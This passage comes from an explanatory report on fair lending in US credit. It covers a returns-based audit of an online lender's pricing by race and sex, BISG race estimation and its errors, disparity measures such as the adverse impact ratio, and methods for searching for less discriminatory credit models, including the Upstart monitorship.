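| Asian | 10.6% | 19.1% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
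| Men | 11.8% | 19.7% | 8.3% |
| Women | 10.5% | 19.6% | 9.1% |

Black borrowers' default rate was 2.7 percentage points higher than white borrowers', but their interest rate was only 0.8 points higher, which was not enough to cover the difference in defaults. Women's default rate was 1.3 points lower than men's, but their interest rate was only 0.1 points lower. Relative to risk, the platform's prices favored Black borrowers over other racial groups and men over women.

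Coots and colleagues tested two innocent explanations for the lender's lower returns from Black borrowers and men, and found little support for either. The lender deliberately aims for higher returns on riskier loans, so the lower returns would make sense if these borrowers were safer. But they were riskier, and the lender's own profit targets for them were among the highest. The gaps also didn't seem to arise because men and Black applicants were better at holding out for good offers. Using a second set of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, the researchers estimated what the returns would have been if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first asked for, and the gaps between groups looked much the same.

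The most likely remaining cause is miscalibration. The platform would not share its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained their own blind model on the same variables. It was accurate for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers and for men, but it clearly understated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overstated that of women. The platform's real prices fit this pattern. Among people charged the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

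### The correction that the law forbids

The researchers then trained a second model that was allowed to use race and sex. Its estimates matched actual default rates in every group, but its AUC was only 0.667, against 0.665 for the blind model, a difference well within the margin of error. A lender that watched only AUC would see no problem with the blind model, because AUC measures ranking, not calibration. This may also explain why Blattner and Nelson gained no accuracy from separate models.

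If the platform switched to the second model, its approval rate would rise by about 1.5 percentage points for women and fall by 0.5 points for men. It would fall by more than 3 points for Black applicants and rise by about 1 point for white, Hispanic and Asian applicants. Average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men, and stay about the same for the other groups.

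ECOA forbids using race or sex to score an applicant, because that is disparate treatment. But a model that ignores group membership can't give accurate estimates for two groups that default at different rates despite having identical files, as in the example of men and women with short credit histories. A lender has to accept estimates that are wrong for at least one group, use group membership, or find new information that accounts for the difference. Coots and colleagues doubt that this information would be easy to identify or collect.

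The two corrections would have very different effects. Calibrating the model for women would also make their access to credit more equal. The ban on using sex, which Congress passed largely to help women get credit, leaves them paying too much at this lender. Calibrating it for Black applicants would mean fewer approvals and higher prices for a group that already has less access to credit. Few people concerned about fair lending would consider that an improvement, although a cheap loan that ends in default doesn't help the borrower much either.

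When Coots and colleagues wrote, charging women more than their risk justified could count as disparate impact, but the law also barred the platform from using sex, the simplest way to close the gap. Under the CFPB's 2026 rule, Regulation B now lets the platform leave the gap alone but still bars it from using sex to correct it.

In experiments with mortgage data, *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) found that adding race had little effect on accuracy or fairness for several types of model. It could help other types, though one type sometimes did worse for minorities. The conflict is real at this lender, but its severity elsewhere depends on the borrowers, the data and the type of model.

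### Refused applicants and estimated race

The returns cover only loans that the platform made. If a lender rejected minority applicants at random but priced the remaining loans fairly, its returns would be equal across groups and the test would not detect the discrimination. So the result applies to pricing and doesn't show whether the platform's approval decisions were fair.

Returns can also differ for reasons no model could have predicted. Borrowers were still repaying three-year loans from 2019 when the pandemic began. If lost jobs and relief payments affected men and women differently, some of the gap in returns would come from the pandemic rather than a flaw in the model. Repeating the audit on loans from a calmer period would help show whether this happened. For Black borrowers, at least, the finding agrees with Bakker and colleagues' result from much broader data.

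The returns test picks up pricing by willingness to pay, since charging more to people who don't shop around raises the return on their loans. Coots and colleagues count this as a strength because, they say, courts in disparate-impact cases have accepted only creditworthiness as a reason for unequal loan terms. In *Miller v. Countrywide Bank* (2008), for example, a federal court in Massachusetts rejected the defense that "market forces" explained why Black borrowers got worse terms. But because the test detects this kind of pricing, it can't by itself distinguish a lender that misjudges risk from one that exploits people who don't compare offers.

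Another weakness is that the platform did not ask borrowers their race or sex but estimated race with BISG, from surnames and addresses, and sex from first names. It could not assign a race to 14.6% of the borrowers or a sex to 17%. Coots and colleagues got similar results when they assigned each person to their most likely group instead of weighting by probability, but both versions rely on the same estimates. They think such estimates may understate the true disparities, as the ZIP-code analysis of VantageScore did. The error need not always be in that direction, though. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) shows that real lending data can violate the assumptions behind these methods, which then produce systematic errors.

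The corrected model used probabilities of race calculated from names and addresses, and the researchers checked its calibration against the same probabilities. Some of what it learned may therefore be about neighborhoods. If the researchers used self-reported race, they might find the model less well calibrated, and the predicted changes in approvals and prices could be larger or smaller.

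## How is a disparity between groups measured?

The invented lender's approval rates, 60% for group A and 42% for group B, were easy to calculate because each applicant's group was given. A real car lender doesn't know its applicants' race, so it has to estimate race before it can measure a gap, and errors in the estimates can make the gap look smaller or larger than it is. Before any of this, testers usually examine the variables in the model.

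### Reviewing the variables

A reviewer removes variables that directly record a protected characteristic, except age, which has its own rules, and then looks for proxies among the rest. One useful check is whether a variable still predicts default within each group. ZIP code failed this check in the earlier example because the members of each group defaulted equally often in both areas. Missed payments would pass it if people who had missed payments defaulted more often than others within both A and B.

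A reviewer who checks variables one at a time will miss some combinations that reveal group membership. Suppose half of 400 applicants belong to group B. The group makes up 80 of the 100 city renters and 80 of the 100 country homeowners, but only 20 of the 100 country renters and 20 of the 100 city homeowners. Half of all renters and half of all city residents are in B, so neither variable alone helps predict group membership. A model that combines them can predict it correctly 80% of the time.

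This limit came up in an outside review of Upstart, an online lending platform whose model used unusual variables such as education. Upstart had agreed with two advocacy groups to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor the model. Partway through, one of the groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2021), cautioned that analyzing the variables could not rule out proxies formed by several of them interacting. In its final report, Relman Colfax (2024) wrote that it had found no quantitative evidence that any variable was a close proxy for a protected characteristic, but that it had found approval disparities for Black applicants. Finding no close proxies among individual variables is therefore weak evidence of equal outcomes, so the lender still has to compare outcomes between groups.

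### Why lenders have to estimate race

Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about race, color, religion, national origin or sex, with mortgages as the main exception. This keeps loan officers from learning facts they might hold against an applicant, but it also keeps the lender's compliance staff and federal examiners from checking directly for discrimination.

The usual substitute is BISG, which estimates race from surname and address. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) explains how the agency applied it to loans other than mortgages. The surname part came from a census list of 151,671 names, which covers about 90% of the population and gives the racial makeup of the people with each name. The address part came from census counts of the adults in each neighborhood. The formula combines them:

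P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to group r. P(g | r) is the share of group r's US population that lives in place g. The denominator adds up the same product for all six census groups, so the six probabilities sum to 1.

The CFPB's example is an applicant named Smith who lives in California.

| Group | Share of Smiths | Share of group living in California | Product | BISG probability |
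| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 73.35% | 7.91% | 5.80% | 72.0% |
| Black | 22.22% | 6.03% | 1.34% | 16.6% |
| Hispanic | 1.56% | 27.76% | 0.43% | 5.4% |
| Multiracial | 1.63% | 17.52% | 0.29% | 3.5% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 33.35% | 0.13% | 1.7% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.85% | 7.86% | 0.07% | 0.8% |

The products add up to 8.06%, so Smith's probability of being Black is 1.34 / 8.06, or 16.6%. It falls from 22.2% because Black Americans are less likely than Americans overall to live in California.

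State-level data is too coarse for real use, so the CFPB used the census block group, an area of perhaps a thousand adults, whenever it could locate the exact address. By the CFPB's population figures, someone named Smith has an 87% probability of being Black in a block group with 800 Black and 200 white adults. In a block group with 50 Black and 950 white adults, the probability is 8%, so the method is badly wrong about a Black resident named Smith.

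### How often the estimates are wrong

The CFPB tested the method on 216,798 mortgage applications for which it knew the applicants' reported race. It had to drop 12% of them, nearly all because the surname was not on the census list. The table gives results for the rest. The last column gives the results when a lender counts people as members of a group only if their probability of belonging to it is at least 80%.

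| Group | Reported share of applicants | Share estimated from probabilities | Members found with an 80% cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 82.9% | 79.7% | 88% |
| Black | 6.2% | 7.5% | 39% |
| Hispanic | 5.8% | 6.1% | 65% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 4.5% | 5.0% | 73% |

The probabilities rank people well, since a randomly chosen Black applicant had a higher estimated probability of being Black than a randomly chosen non-Black applicant 95% of the time. But adding up the probabilities overstated the number of Black applicants by 20%, probably because the census figures describe the whole population, and a larger share of mortgage applicants is white.

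The cutoff does worse at finding all the members of a group, missing 61% of Black applicants and labeling 25% fewer people Hispanic than had reported being Hispanic. The CFPB therefore used the probabilities directly. The Smith in the mostly Black neighborhood adds 0.87 to the lender's count of Black applicants and, if approved, 0.87 to its count of Black approvals.

Black applicants are the hardest to identify by surname. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, trace this largely to slavery, which left Black and white Americans with many of the same surnames. In the CFPB's data, the correlation between reported race and the probability of that race estimated from surname alone was 0.40 for Black applicants, compared with 0.78 for Hispanic and 0.81 for Asian applicants.

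### How the errors change a measured gap

Suppose the invented lender has to guess its applicants' groups and is right for 86% of them. It labels 2,000 people as B, 700 of whom are really in A, and 8,000 people as A, 700 of whom are really in B. If the mislabeled people are typical of their true groups, the lender finds approval rates of 48% for "B" and 58% for "A". It measures a gap of 10 points instead of the true 18 because each label covers a mixture of both groups.

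Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) show in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that the same mixing happens in regressions, which adjust for other differences between applicants. Estimates for minority groups move toward the majority group's, so the estimated disparity shrinks even when most of the race labels are right.

BISG's errors are not random, though, so they can widen the measured gap instead of narrowing it. BISG tends to misread members of minorities in affluent neighborhoods as white, according to work reviewed in *STRATA* (2025), and Greenwald and colleagues found that it more often mistakes other people for Black in poorer areas. Suppose the 700 members of A whom the lender labels as B are richer than usual and it approves 65% of them, while the 700 members of B it labels as A are poorer and it approves 35%. The lender now finds approval rates of 31.5% for A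 and 62.6% for B, a gap of 31 points, although the true gap is still 18.

Studies with a benchmark for race have found errors in both directions:

- Zhang (2018), in *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies*, compared several methods with the race reported on mortgage applications. BISG predicted it best, but according to Xin and colleagues, regressions based on BISG still overstated the racial disparities.
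- Greenwald and colleagues studied about 12,000 small-business owners who had applied for loans through an online marketplace. They classified the owners' race from their LinkedIn photos, which matched self-reported race much better than BISG did. The gap in approval rates between Black and other applicants was 2.3 percentage points with the photos but only 1.3 with BISG, so BISG hid 43% of it.
- Xin and colleagues linked North Carolina voters' self-reported race to car-insurance premiums by ZIP code and found that the measured disparity could come out too small or too large.

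The 2018 paper *Fairness Under Unawareness* was partly a response to the Ally dispute, in which critics argued that BISG exaggerated the harm. Their argument was plausible because BISG can overstate a gap where location and income are closely linked, as in the second calculation above. But this doesn't mean that BISG exaggerates gaps at every lender.

Greenwald and colleagues suggest a further reason for the understatement. A lender that knows regulators will use BISG can pass the test by approving more people with high estimated probabilities of being Black, some of whom are not Black. The understatement was larger for banks and other traditional lenders than for online ones. That fits the theory, since regulators watch banks more closely, but the two kinds of lender differ in many other ways.

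*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* shows that under realistic conditions neither the cutoff method nor the probability method converges on the true disparity as the sample grows, so a large lender's estimate can be wrong even when its sampling error is very small.

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) proposes a correction. It assumes that surname has no effect on the outcome once race, location and the other recorded factors are known. This assumption is reasonable for an automated model that does not use names, but it would have failed at Citibank, where employees allegedly singled out applicants with Armenian surnames. A lender that also makes mortgages can check its method against the reported race of its mortgage applicants, although they may differ from its car-loan applicants.

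### Comparing approvals, scores and similar applicants

Once each applicant has a group or a probability of belonging to each group, the lender can calculate disparities. Charles River Associates' *What is Disparate Impact Testing* (2023) lists several measures that consultants use, and most reviews include more than one.

The adverse impact ratio is the protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. For the invented lender it is 42 / 60 = 0.70. According to Greenwald and colleagues, federal examiners also start by comparing approval rates and treat a wide gap as a reason to investigate further.

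The standardized mean difference is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. If group A averages 654 and group B averages 620 on a score with a standard deviation of 75, the difference is 34 / 75, or about 0.45 standard deviations. This measure needs no cutoff, so the lender can use it before deciding whom to approve.

The ratio, by contrast, depends heavily on the cutoff. Suppose the scores in both groups follow a bell curve and the averages are 0.455 standard deviations apart. This gap produces the lender's actual approval rates at its present cutoff.

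| Cutoff | A approved | B approved | Adverse impact ratio | B's refusal rate divided by A's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 20% | 9.7% | 0.49 | 1.13 |
| Present | 60% | 42% | 0.70 | 1.45 |
| Lenient | 90% | 79.6% | 0.88 | 2.04 |

The same scores give a ratio of 0.49 or 0.88, depending on how many people the lender wants to approve. The ratio looks best at the lenient cutoff, but there the lender refuses members of B twice as often as members of A. A lender comparing two models should therefore set both cutoffs to approve the same total number of people. Otherwise, differences in the ratio may be due more to the cutoffs than to the models.

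The marginal effect is the difference in approval probability associated with belonging to the protected group, usually after adjusting for other factors. Without adjustment, it is 18 percentage points here. Suppose the lender rejects anyone with less than three years of credit history, which excludes 800 applicants in A and 500 in B. Among the remaining applicants, the lender approves 4,800 of 7,200 in A (66.7%) and 840 of 1,500 in B (56%), so the marginal effect falls to 10.7 points.

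Whether to make this adjustment depends on what the tester wants to know. A tester checking whether loan officers treat similar people alike should adjust for the rule, because the officers are only following it. If the tester is challenging the rule, adjusting for it would remove the effect in dispute, so the tester should not do so. Coots and colleagues point out that if an auditor adjusts for everything a blind automated model uses, the marginal effect of race will be zero, however the model's decisions affect different groups. If the auditor leaves out something the model uses, the result can mislead in either direction.

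### Chance and the four-fifths rule

A gap can arise by chance, so testers calculate how likely that is. The invented lender approved 5,640 of its 10,000 applicants, or 56.4%. If group made no difference, random variation in the gap between A and B would have a standard error of

√(0.564 × 0.436 × (1/8,000 + 1/2,000)) = 0.0124, or 1.24 percentage points.

The invented lender's 18-point gap is about 14.5 times its standard error. This multiple is the z statistic. Chance alone would put it above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

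Statistical significance depends on the number of applicants as well as the size of the gap. A small lender that approved 30 of 50 applicants in A and 21 of 50 in B would have the same ratio, 0.70, but a z of only 1.8. A lender with 500,000 applicants in each group and approval rates of 60% and 59.5% would have a z of about 5, although few people would consider a gap of half a percentage point important. Testers therefore also ask whether a gap is large enough to matter in practice.

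Many people judge this ratio by the four-fifths rule, which comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, hiring guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The invented lender's ratio of 0.70 is below that threshold. In the earlier example, where random mislabeling shrank the gap, the measured ratio is 0.83, so the lender would pass because its guesses about race were poor.

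No federal lending statute or regulation sets this or any other numerical threshold. Even in hiring, the rule only helps agencies decide which cases deserve attention. An employer whose ratio falls below 0.80 can still justify its test. A ratio above 0.80 does not guarantee that the employer will win, because the guidelines can count smaller differences that are statistically and practically significant. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) criticizes researchers on algorithmic fairness for equating the rule with the legal doctrine.

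The rule may soon lose its official status in hiring too. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces that law, has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Lenders can keep using 0.80 as an internal warning level, because the rule never bound them.

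### What repayment records add

None of these measures shows whether a gap reflects a real difference in risk. For that, the lender needs to know who repaid.

Repayment records show whether the model is calibrated within each group. Suppose the model predicted an average default risk of 6% for the 840 approved members of B, or about 50 defaults, but only 34 defaulted. Chance would rarely produce a shortfall that large (z is about −2.4), so the model probably overstates B's risk, and some of the B applicants it refused may have been good borrowers.

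Error rates start from whether people would have repaid and measure how the lender treated them. One is the share the lender refused among people who would have repaid, and another is the share it approved among people who would have defaulted. The lender can only estimate these rates because it has no repayment records for the people it refused.

### Why the measures can't all be equal

Suppose a model sorts applicants into a low-risk class, in which 5% default, and a high-risk class, in which 25% default. These rates hold in both of the groups being compared, so the model is calibrated. The lender approves only the low-risk class.

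| Per 1,000 applicants | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low risk / high risk | 800 / 200 | 500 / 500 |
| Would default | 90 | 150 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 50% |
| Default rate among the approved | 5% | 5% |
| Share of repayers refused | 16% (150 of 910) | 44% (375 of 850) |
| Share of defaulters approved | 44% (40 of 90) | 17% (25 of 150) |

The lender applies the same standard to everyone, and approved borrowers default equally often in both groups. Yet an applicant from B who would repay is more than twice as likely to be refused as one from A. To refuse such applicants at the same rate in both groups, the lender would have to approve about 313 high-risk applicants from B as well. The default rate among its approved borrowers in B would then rise to 12.7%, against 5% in A. It would also apply a different cutoff to each group, which is disparate treatment.

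A better model could narrow these differences, but simple algebra shows that they can't all disappear. Let p be a group's default rate, t the share of its repayers whom the lender approves, f the share of its defaulters whom it approves, and d the default rate among those it approves. For every 100 people in the group, the lender approves 100pf who will default and 100(1 − p)t who will repay. Therefore:

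d / (1 − d) = [p / (1 − p)] × (f / t)

If the default rate p differs between the two groups, at least one of d, t and f must also differ, unless the lender approves no one who will default, which makes both d and f zero. No real credit model comes close to that.

Two people may therefore agree on every number and still disagree about whether a model is fair. One emphasizes that borrowers with the same estimated risk default equally often, and the other that reliable borrowers in group B are refused more often. In the example both are right, and no change to the model's cutoffs would satisfy both.

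### Which measure fits which legal question

Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, tried to bring research on fair machine learning closer to US lending regulation. The legal questions considerably narrow the choice of disparity measure.

| Legal question | Most relevant measure | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did staff treat similar applicants differently? | Marginal effect, adjusted for the lender's criteria | Misleading if the auditor lacks a factor the staff used |
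| Does a rule or model exclude one group more than another? | Adverse impact ratio or standardized mean difference, with a significance test | Ignores differences in risk |
| Does creditworthiness justify the gap? | Calibration by group or, for prices, the lender's returns | Usually covers only approved borrowers |

Only the top row concerns disparate treatment, which is all that Regulation B now covers. A gap in raw approval rates is poor evidence of intent at a lender whose model is fully automated, since the same gap would appear if the groups differed in risk. The other two rows correspond to steps in a disparate-impact case, so they matter for mortgages, in states such as New Jersey, and in the EU.

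US law has no obvious requirement that a model's error rates be equal across groups. Courts ask whether a lender's criteria are related to creditworthiness, and a calibrated model can meet that standard while rejecting a far larger share of reliable borrowers in one group than in another. Those borrowers still have a grievance, but the lender can't resolve it by moving the cutoff for their group, so they would benefit more from a model that could distinguish them from people who will default.

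## How do lenders look for a less discriminatory model?

The invented lender approves 60% of group A and 42% of group B, an adverse impact ratio of 0.70. Suppose its analysts train an alternative model on the same data. With this model, the lender would approve 59% of A and 48% of B. The ratio would rise to 0.81, but the AUC would drop from 0.75 to 0.74. Out of 10,000 applicants, 120 more people in B and 80 fewer in A would get a loan. Whether the lender has to switch depends on how much the 0.01 drop in AUC matters.

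### Many models, nearly the same accuracy

Alternatives like this exist because of model multiplicity, which means that many models predict about equally well but decide differently for individuals or groups. Suppose a lender tests two models on ten past borrowers, five from group A and five from group B, and three in each group repaid. The first model's only errors are refusing two repayers in B, so it approves three people from A and one from B. The second model's only errors are refusing one repayer in each group, so it approves two from each. Both models are correct for eight of the ten borrowers.

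Some of this variation is accidental. Training involves random choices, such as which borrowers go into the training sample, so a second run produces a slightly different model. Emily Black and colleagues argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that unless a model is already as accurate as the data allow, another model must exist that is about as accurate and makes different predictions. They conclude that a lender can almost certainly find a less discriminatory model with some effort, though finding the least discriminatory one is hard. Their argument guarantees only that the predictions differ, so a lender still has to check that the gap between groups is smaller and stays smaller with new applicants.

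The third step of a disparate-impact case matters so much for machine learning because multiplicity means a comparable model with a smaller gap may well exist.

### How much accuracy may a lender give up?

In an FHA lawsuit, the court decides whether a less discriminatory model's loss in performance is acceptable. Until then, the lender's own staff decide, with little guidance. Some courts require an alternative to be "equally effective". HUD's 2013 regulation omits those words and requires only that another practice could serve the lender's interests. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) concludes that neither courts nor agencies have set a concrete threshold. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) notes that regulators and lenders usually settle before anyone argues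 about alternatives.

The size of the loss in performance also depends on the measure. Suppose the invented lender makes one-year loans of $10,000 at 10% interest, borrows at 4%, and recovers half the principal after a default. It then earns $600 on a repaid loan and loses $5,400 on a default. If 5.0% of approved borrowers default under the current model and 5.2% under the alternative, defaults rise from 282 to 295 and profit falls from $1,692,000 to $1,638,000. Switching models therefore lowers profit by 3.2% and raises defaults by 4.6%, while AUC falls by 1.3%. In a lawsuit, the lender would stress the rise in defaults, and the applicant would stress the smaller fall in AUC.

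Some lenders set a limit in advance, for example that KS may not fall by more than 5%. They may take that limit from their rules on when to rebuild an aging model. This is sensible because a lender that accepts a 5% decline as its model ages can hardly justify rejecting a 3% decline that would help group B. Other lenders allow no decline at all, according to interviewees in *The Fair Lending Model* (2026).

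Traditional searches measure disparity only by whether groups receive equal decisions, as Caro and Nelson (2024) point out in *The Arity of Disparity*. A ratio of 0.81 doesn't show whether the additional borrowers in B will repay. If their true risk is about 8%, the current model was overstating it and the lender was turning away good business. If it is 15%, the alternative understates their risk, and the lender has narrowed the gap by making loans it would normally refuse.

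### Four ways to search

**Dropping variables.** The oldest method is to remove one variable, refit the model, record its accuracy and the gap between groups, then put the variable back and move on to the next. The lender then leaves out any variable that widens the gap but adds little accuracy. Sometimes replacing a variable works better than dropping it. Gross income, for instance, makes older applicants with untaxed income look poorer than they are, and adjusting it for tax corrects this without losing the information.

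Removing one variable at a time works well for a scorecard with a dozen variables. In a machine-learning model with 200, it changes little because the remaining variables often carry much of the same information as the one removed. Testing the removal of every possible pair would take 19,900 tests.

**Training many models.** Analysts can instead train hundreds of models, varying the combination of variables, the random numbers and settings such as the depth of the decision trees. They discard any that fall below a minimum accuracy and choose the remaining model with the smallest gap. They need data on race or sex only to compare the finished models.

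A less expensive search compares whole families of models, such as logistic regression and decision trees, before tuning any of them. In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, most of them at the National Fair Housing Alliance, propose this as a minimum for lenders with few resources. They compare how much each family widens access to credit and how much it harms minority borrowers, then choose among the trade-offs. They demonstrated the method on public data from 2021 mortgage applications. The data records lenders' decisions but not repayment, so it is a weak test of whether a fairer model would also predict default well.

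**Penalizing the gap during training.** Training normally looks for the model with the smallest prediction error. The analyst can change the goal to

minimize: prediction error + λ × gap between groups

When λ is 0, this gives the ordinary model. Higher values give models with smaller gaps and usually somewhat larger errors, and the lender chooses among them. In adversarial debiasing, a variant of this method, a separate model detects differences between groups in the credit model's output, and training adjusts the credit model to reduce them. Another variant, distribution matching, pushes the groups' scores toward the same overall pattern. The National Fair Housing Alliance reports that distribution matching cut racial disparities in mortgage approvals by 13% and borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants by 20% without hurting accuracy.

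**Exact optimization.** Gillis, Meursault and Ustun built a method that, unlike these, can prove that no better model exists. It works for models that add up weighted variables and compare the total with a cutoff. The new model may not refuse a larger share of repayers or approve a larger share of defaulters than the lender's current model. Within those limits, a computer program looks for the weights that give the smallest gap between groups in the share of repayers refused. As it searches, it rules out sets of weights that can't beat the best model so far and calculates a floor that no model of this type can go below. If the best model's gap reaches that floor, no model of this type can do better within the limits.

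Gillis and colleagues ran 18 such audits on three public datasets, with two kinds of starting model and three economic scenarios. They found a smaller gap every time, and in 14 audits they proved the result optimal, often within minutes. In data from the credit-scoring company FICO, the gap for one logistic regression fell from 13.9 percentage points to 3.3, and both error rates fell slightly. For that dataset, they compared people with thin credit files to everyone else, as a stand-in for protected groups.

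The improvement held up on new borrowers in 15 of the 18 audits, but some of the datasets were very small. The search on the German dataset used only 200 of its 1,000 borrowers, with 56 variables. In one audit, the new model refused none of the borrowers in that sample who repaid, while the original had refused 36% of them. This drop is probably due more to the program memorizing those 200 people than to a better way of lending.

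Lenders can also buy these tools. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), a project with the Stanford economists Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, the nonprofit FinRegLab evaluated products from seven companies and several open-source tools. One of the seven, SolasAI, is among the companies suing the CFPB over its 2026 rule. Switching to machine learning can widen gaps, as Fuster and colleagues found in mortgage pricing, but FinRegLab concluded that it could also make credit decisions fairer because it gives lenders stronger tools for reducing disparate impact.

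### Will the smaller gap last?

When a lender picks the model with the smallest gap in approval rates between groups out of a hundred, that gap is small partly by chance. The problem is worse in a lawsuit, because the plaintiff can search for an alternative model using data that already shows who applied. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) gives the extreme example of a rule that approves exactly those people in the lender's old records who repaid, and everyone who has applied since. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old records and has no gap among the recent applicants. No lender could use it, but a complex model that has memorized its data has the same fault to a lesser degree.

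Laufer and colleagues therefore argue that a court should ask whether an alternative model can reasonably be expected to be as accurate as the lender's on future applicants, with a significantly smaller gap between groups. Measured performance alone isn't enough to show this. The standard would be harder to meet with an elaborate neural network than with a simple scorecard, because the network is more likely to have fit quirks of the data.

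Laufer and colleagues also think that a court deciding whether the lender did wrong should rely on the data the lender had when it chose its model. Otherwise, a lender that picked at random between two seemingly identical models could be liable because the other one later turned out better. A court deciding what the lender must do from now on has good reason to use the newer data as well. They leave this tension unresolved.

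They then tested how well a simple search works on new data. They trained 10,000 versions of each type of model, drew 100 at random, chose the one with the smallest gap in approvals on one set of data and measured its gap on another. On a dataset for predicting who earns over $50,000 a year, the chosen model's gap was smaller than the average model's by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees, 1.7 for logistic regression and at most about 1 for random forests, which combine many trees. Accuracy improved slightly for random forests but fell somewhat for logistic regression. On the German credit data, where the gap was already small, the search produced no reliable improvement.

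The chosen model was the best of the 100 on new data 73% of the time for decision trees, and between 30% and 37% of the time for random forests. A lender that searches honestly will therefore often reject a model that later proves less discriminatory, and Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing it for that. Their warning matters for mortgage lenders in New Jersey, where the best defense is a record of the alternatives considered, because a plaintiff could use the same record to see which models the lender turned down.

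### When may a lender stop looking?

Laufer and colleagues proved that accuracy and equal approval rates conflict only in extremely accurate models, so the conflict makes searching pointless only for a lender whose model is that accurate. Suppose 9% of the invented lender's applicants in group A would default and 15% in group B. A model's score is the share of repayers it approves minus the share of defaulters it approves, which at the best cutoff equals KS. A model that predicted every default correctly would approve 91% of A and 85% of B and score a perfect 1. To close the 6-point gap, the lender would have to refuse 480 people in A who would have repaid, or 5.3% of all repayers, which would lower the score to 0.947.

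For any model that scores below 0.947, some other rule performs equally well with no gap between groups. Real credit models score between about 0.3 and 0.7, so a conflict between performance and fairness is not mathematically inevitable for them. But the proof doesn't help the lender find the better rule, which may depend on information that nobody has.

Finding the least discriminatory rule is also NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But Laufer and colleagues show that a lender with full information could get as close as it liked to the best rule with reasonable effort. If the law requires only a noticeably better alternative, the difficulty of finding the perfect model is a poor excuse for not finding a better one.

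The lender still needs to know when to stop. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026) work out a rule in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. The lender decides how much of a reduction in the gap would justify the cost of training another model. It then trains models one after another and, after each, calculates an upper limit on the improvement it can expect from the next. The simplest version multiplies the smallest gap so far by the highest plausible chance that the next model will beat it. After t models, with a 5% risk of error, that chance is

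1 − ((t − 1) / 0.05 + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

If the smallest gap so far is 12 points, the limit is 1.4 points after 60 models and 0.2 points after 500. A lender that considers 0.2 points too small to pursue could stop after about 500 models and show its calculation to a court.

The rule is cautious. In tests on public data, the actual gain from training another model fell to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than 10. The lowest and highest gaps among the retrained models were often 20 points apart, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5 points. Computing cost about $165 for 4 million models.

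These figures probably make the search look easier than it would be for a bank. Each model in the tests used at most 3,000 records, while a bank may have millions. Hays and colleagues expect that with more data each model would cost more to train and the models would differ less from one another. Their three datasets cover income, employment and whether a mortgage application succeeded, but not loan repayment. The rule also covers only one way of producing models, so it can't show whether the lender should have collected different data.

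### The Upstart monitorship

The fullest public account of such a search at a working lender comes from Upstart. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges more than otherwise similar borrowers. Upstart disputed the finding, but that December it agreed with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let Relman Colfax monitor its model. The monitor's team included BLDS, another of the companies now suing the CFPB.

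Under the agreement (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020), the monitor was to look for alternatives that "maintain" the model's predictiveness. The parties disagreed for much of the next three years about what "maintain" meant.

Before the testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores and grouped them by graduates' later income instead. It also adjusted the figures so that colleges where one minority group makes up at least 80% of students had the same average as other colleges.

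The monitor compared approval rates without adjusting for creditworthiness, because even a legitimate criterion may have a less harmful substitute. It searched for alternatives if a group's adverse impact ratio was below 0.90, a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule. Only the ratio for Black applicants was that low. The monitor then used an optimization program to try many combinations of Upstart's variables and tuned the settings of the resulting models. It would not recommend an alternative that created a significant new gap for another group or predicted some group's risk much less accurately.

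Two candidate models stood out in the 2022 report. Upstart measures accuracy with its own error metric, which covers both default and early repayment. A lower value is better.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Adverse impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher | At least 0.90 |
| Loans accepted by borrowers | +3.7% | +10.5% |
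| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Monitor's view | Probably viable | Not recommended |

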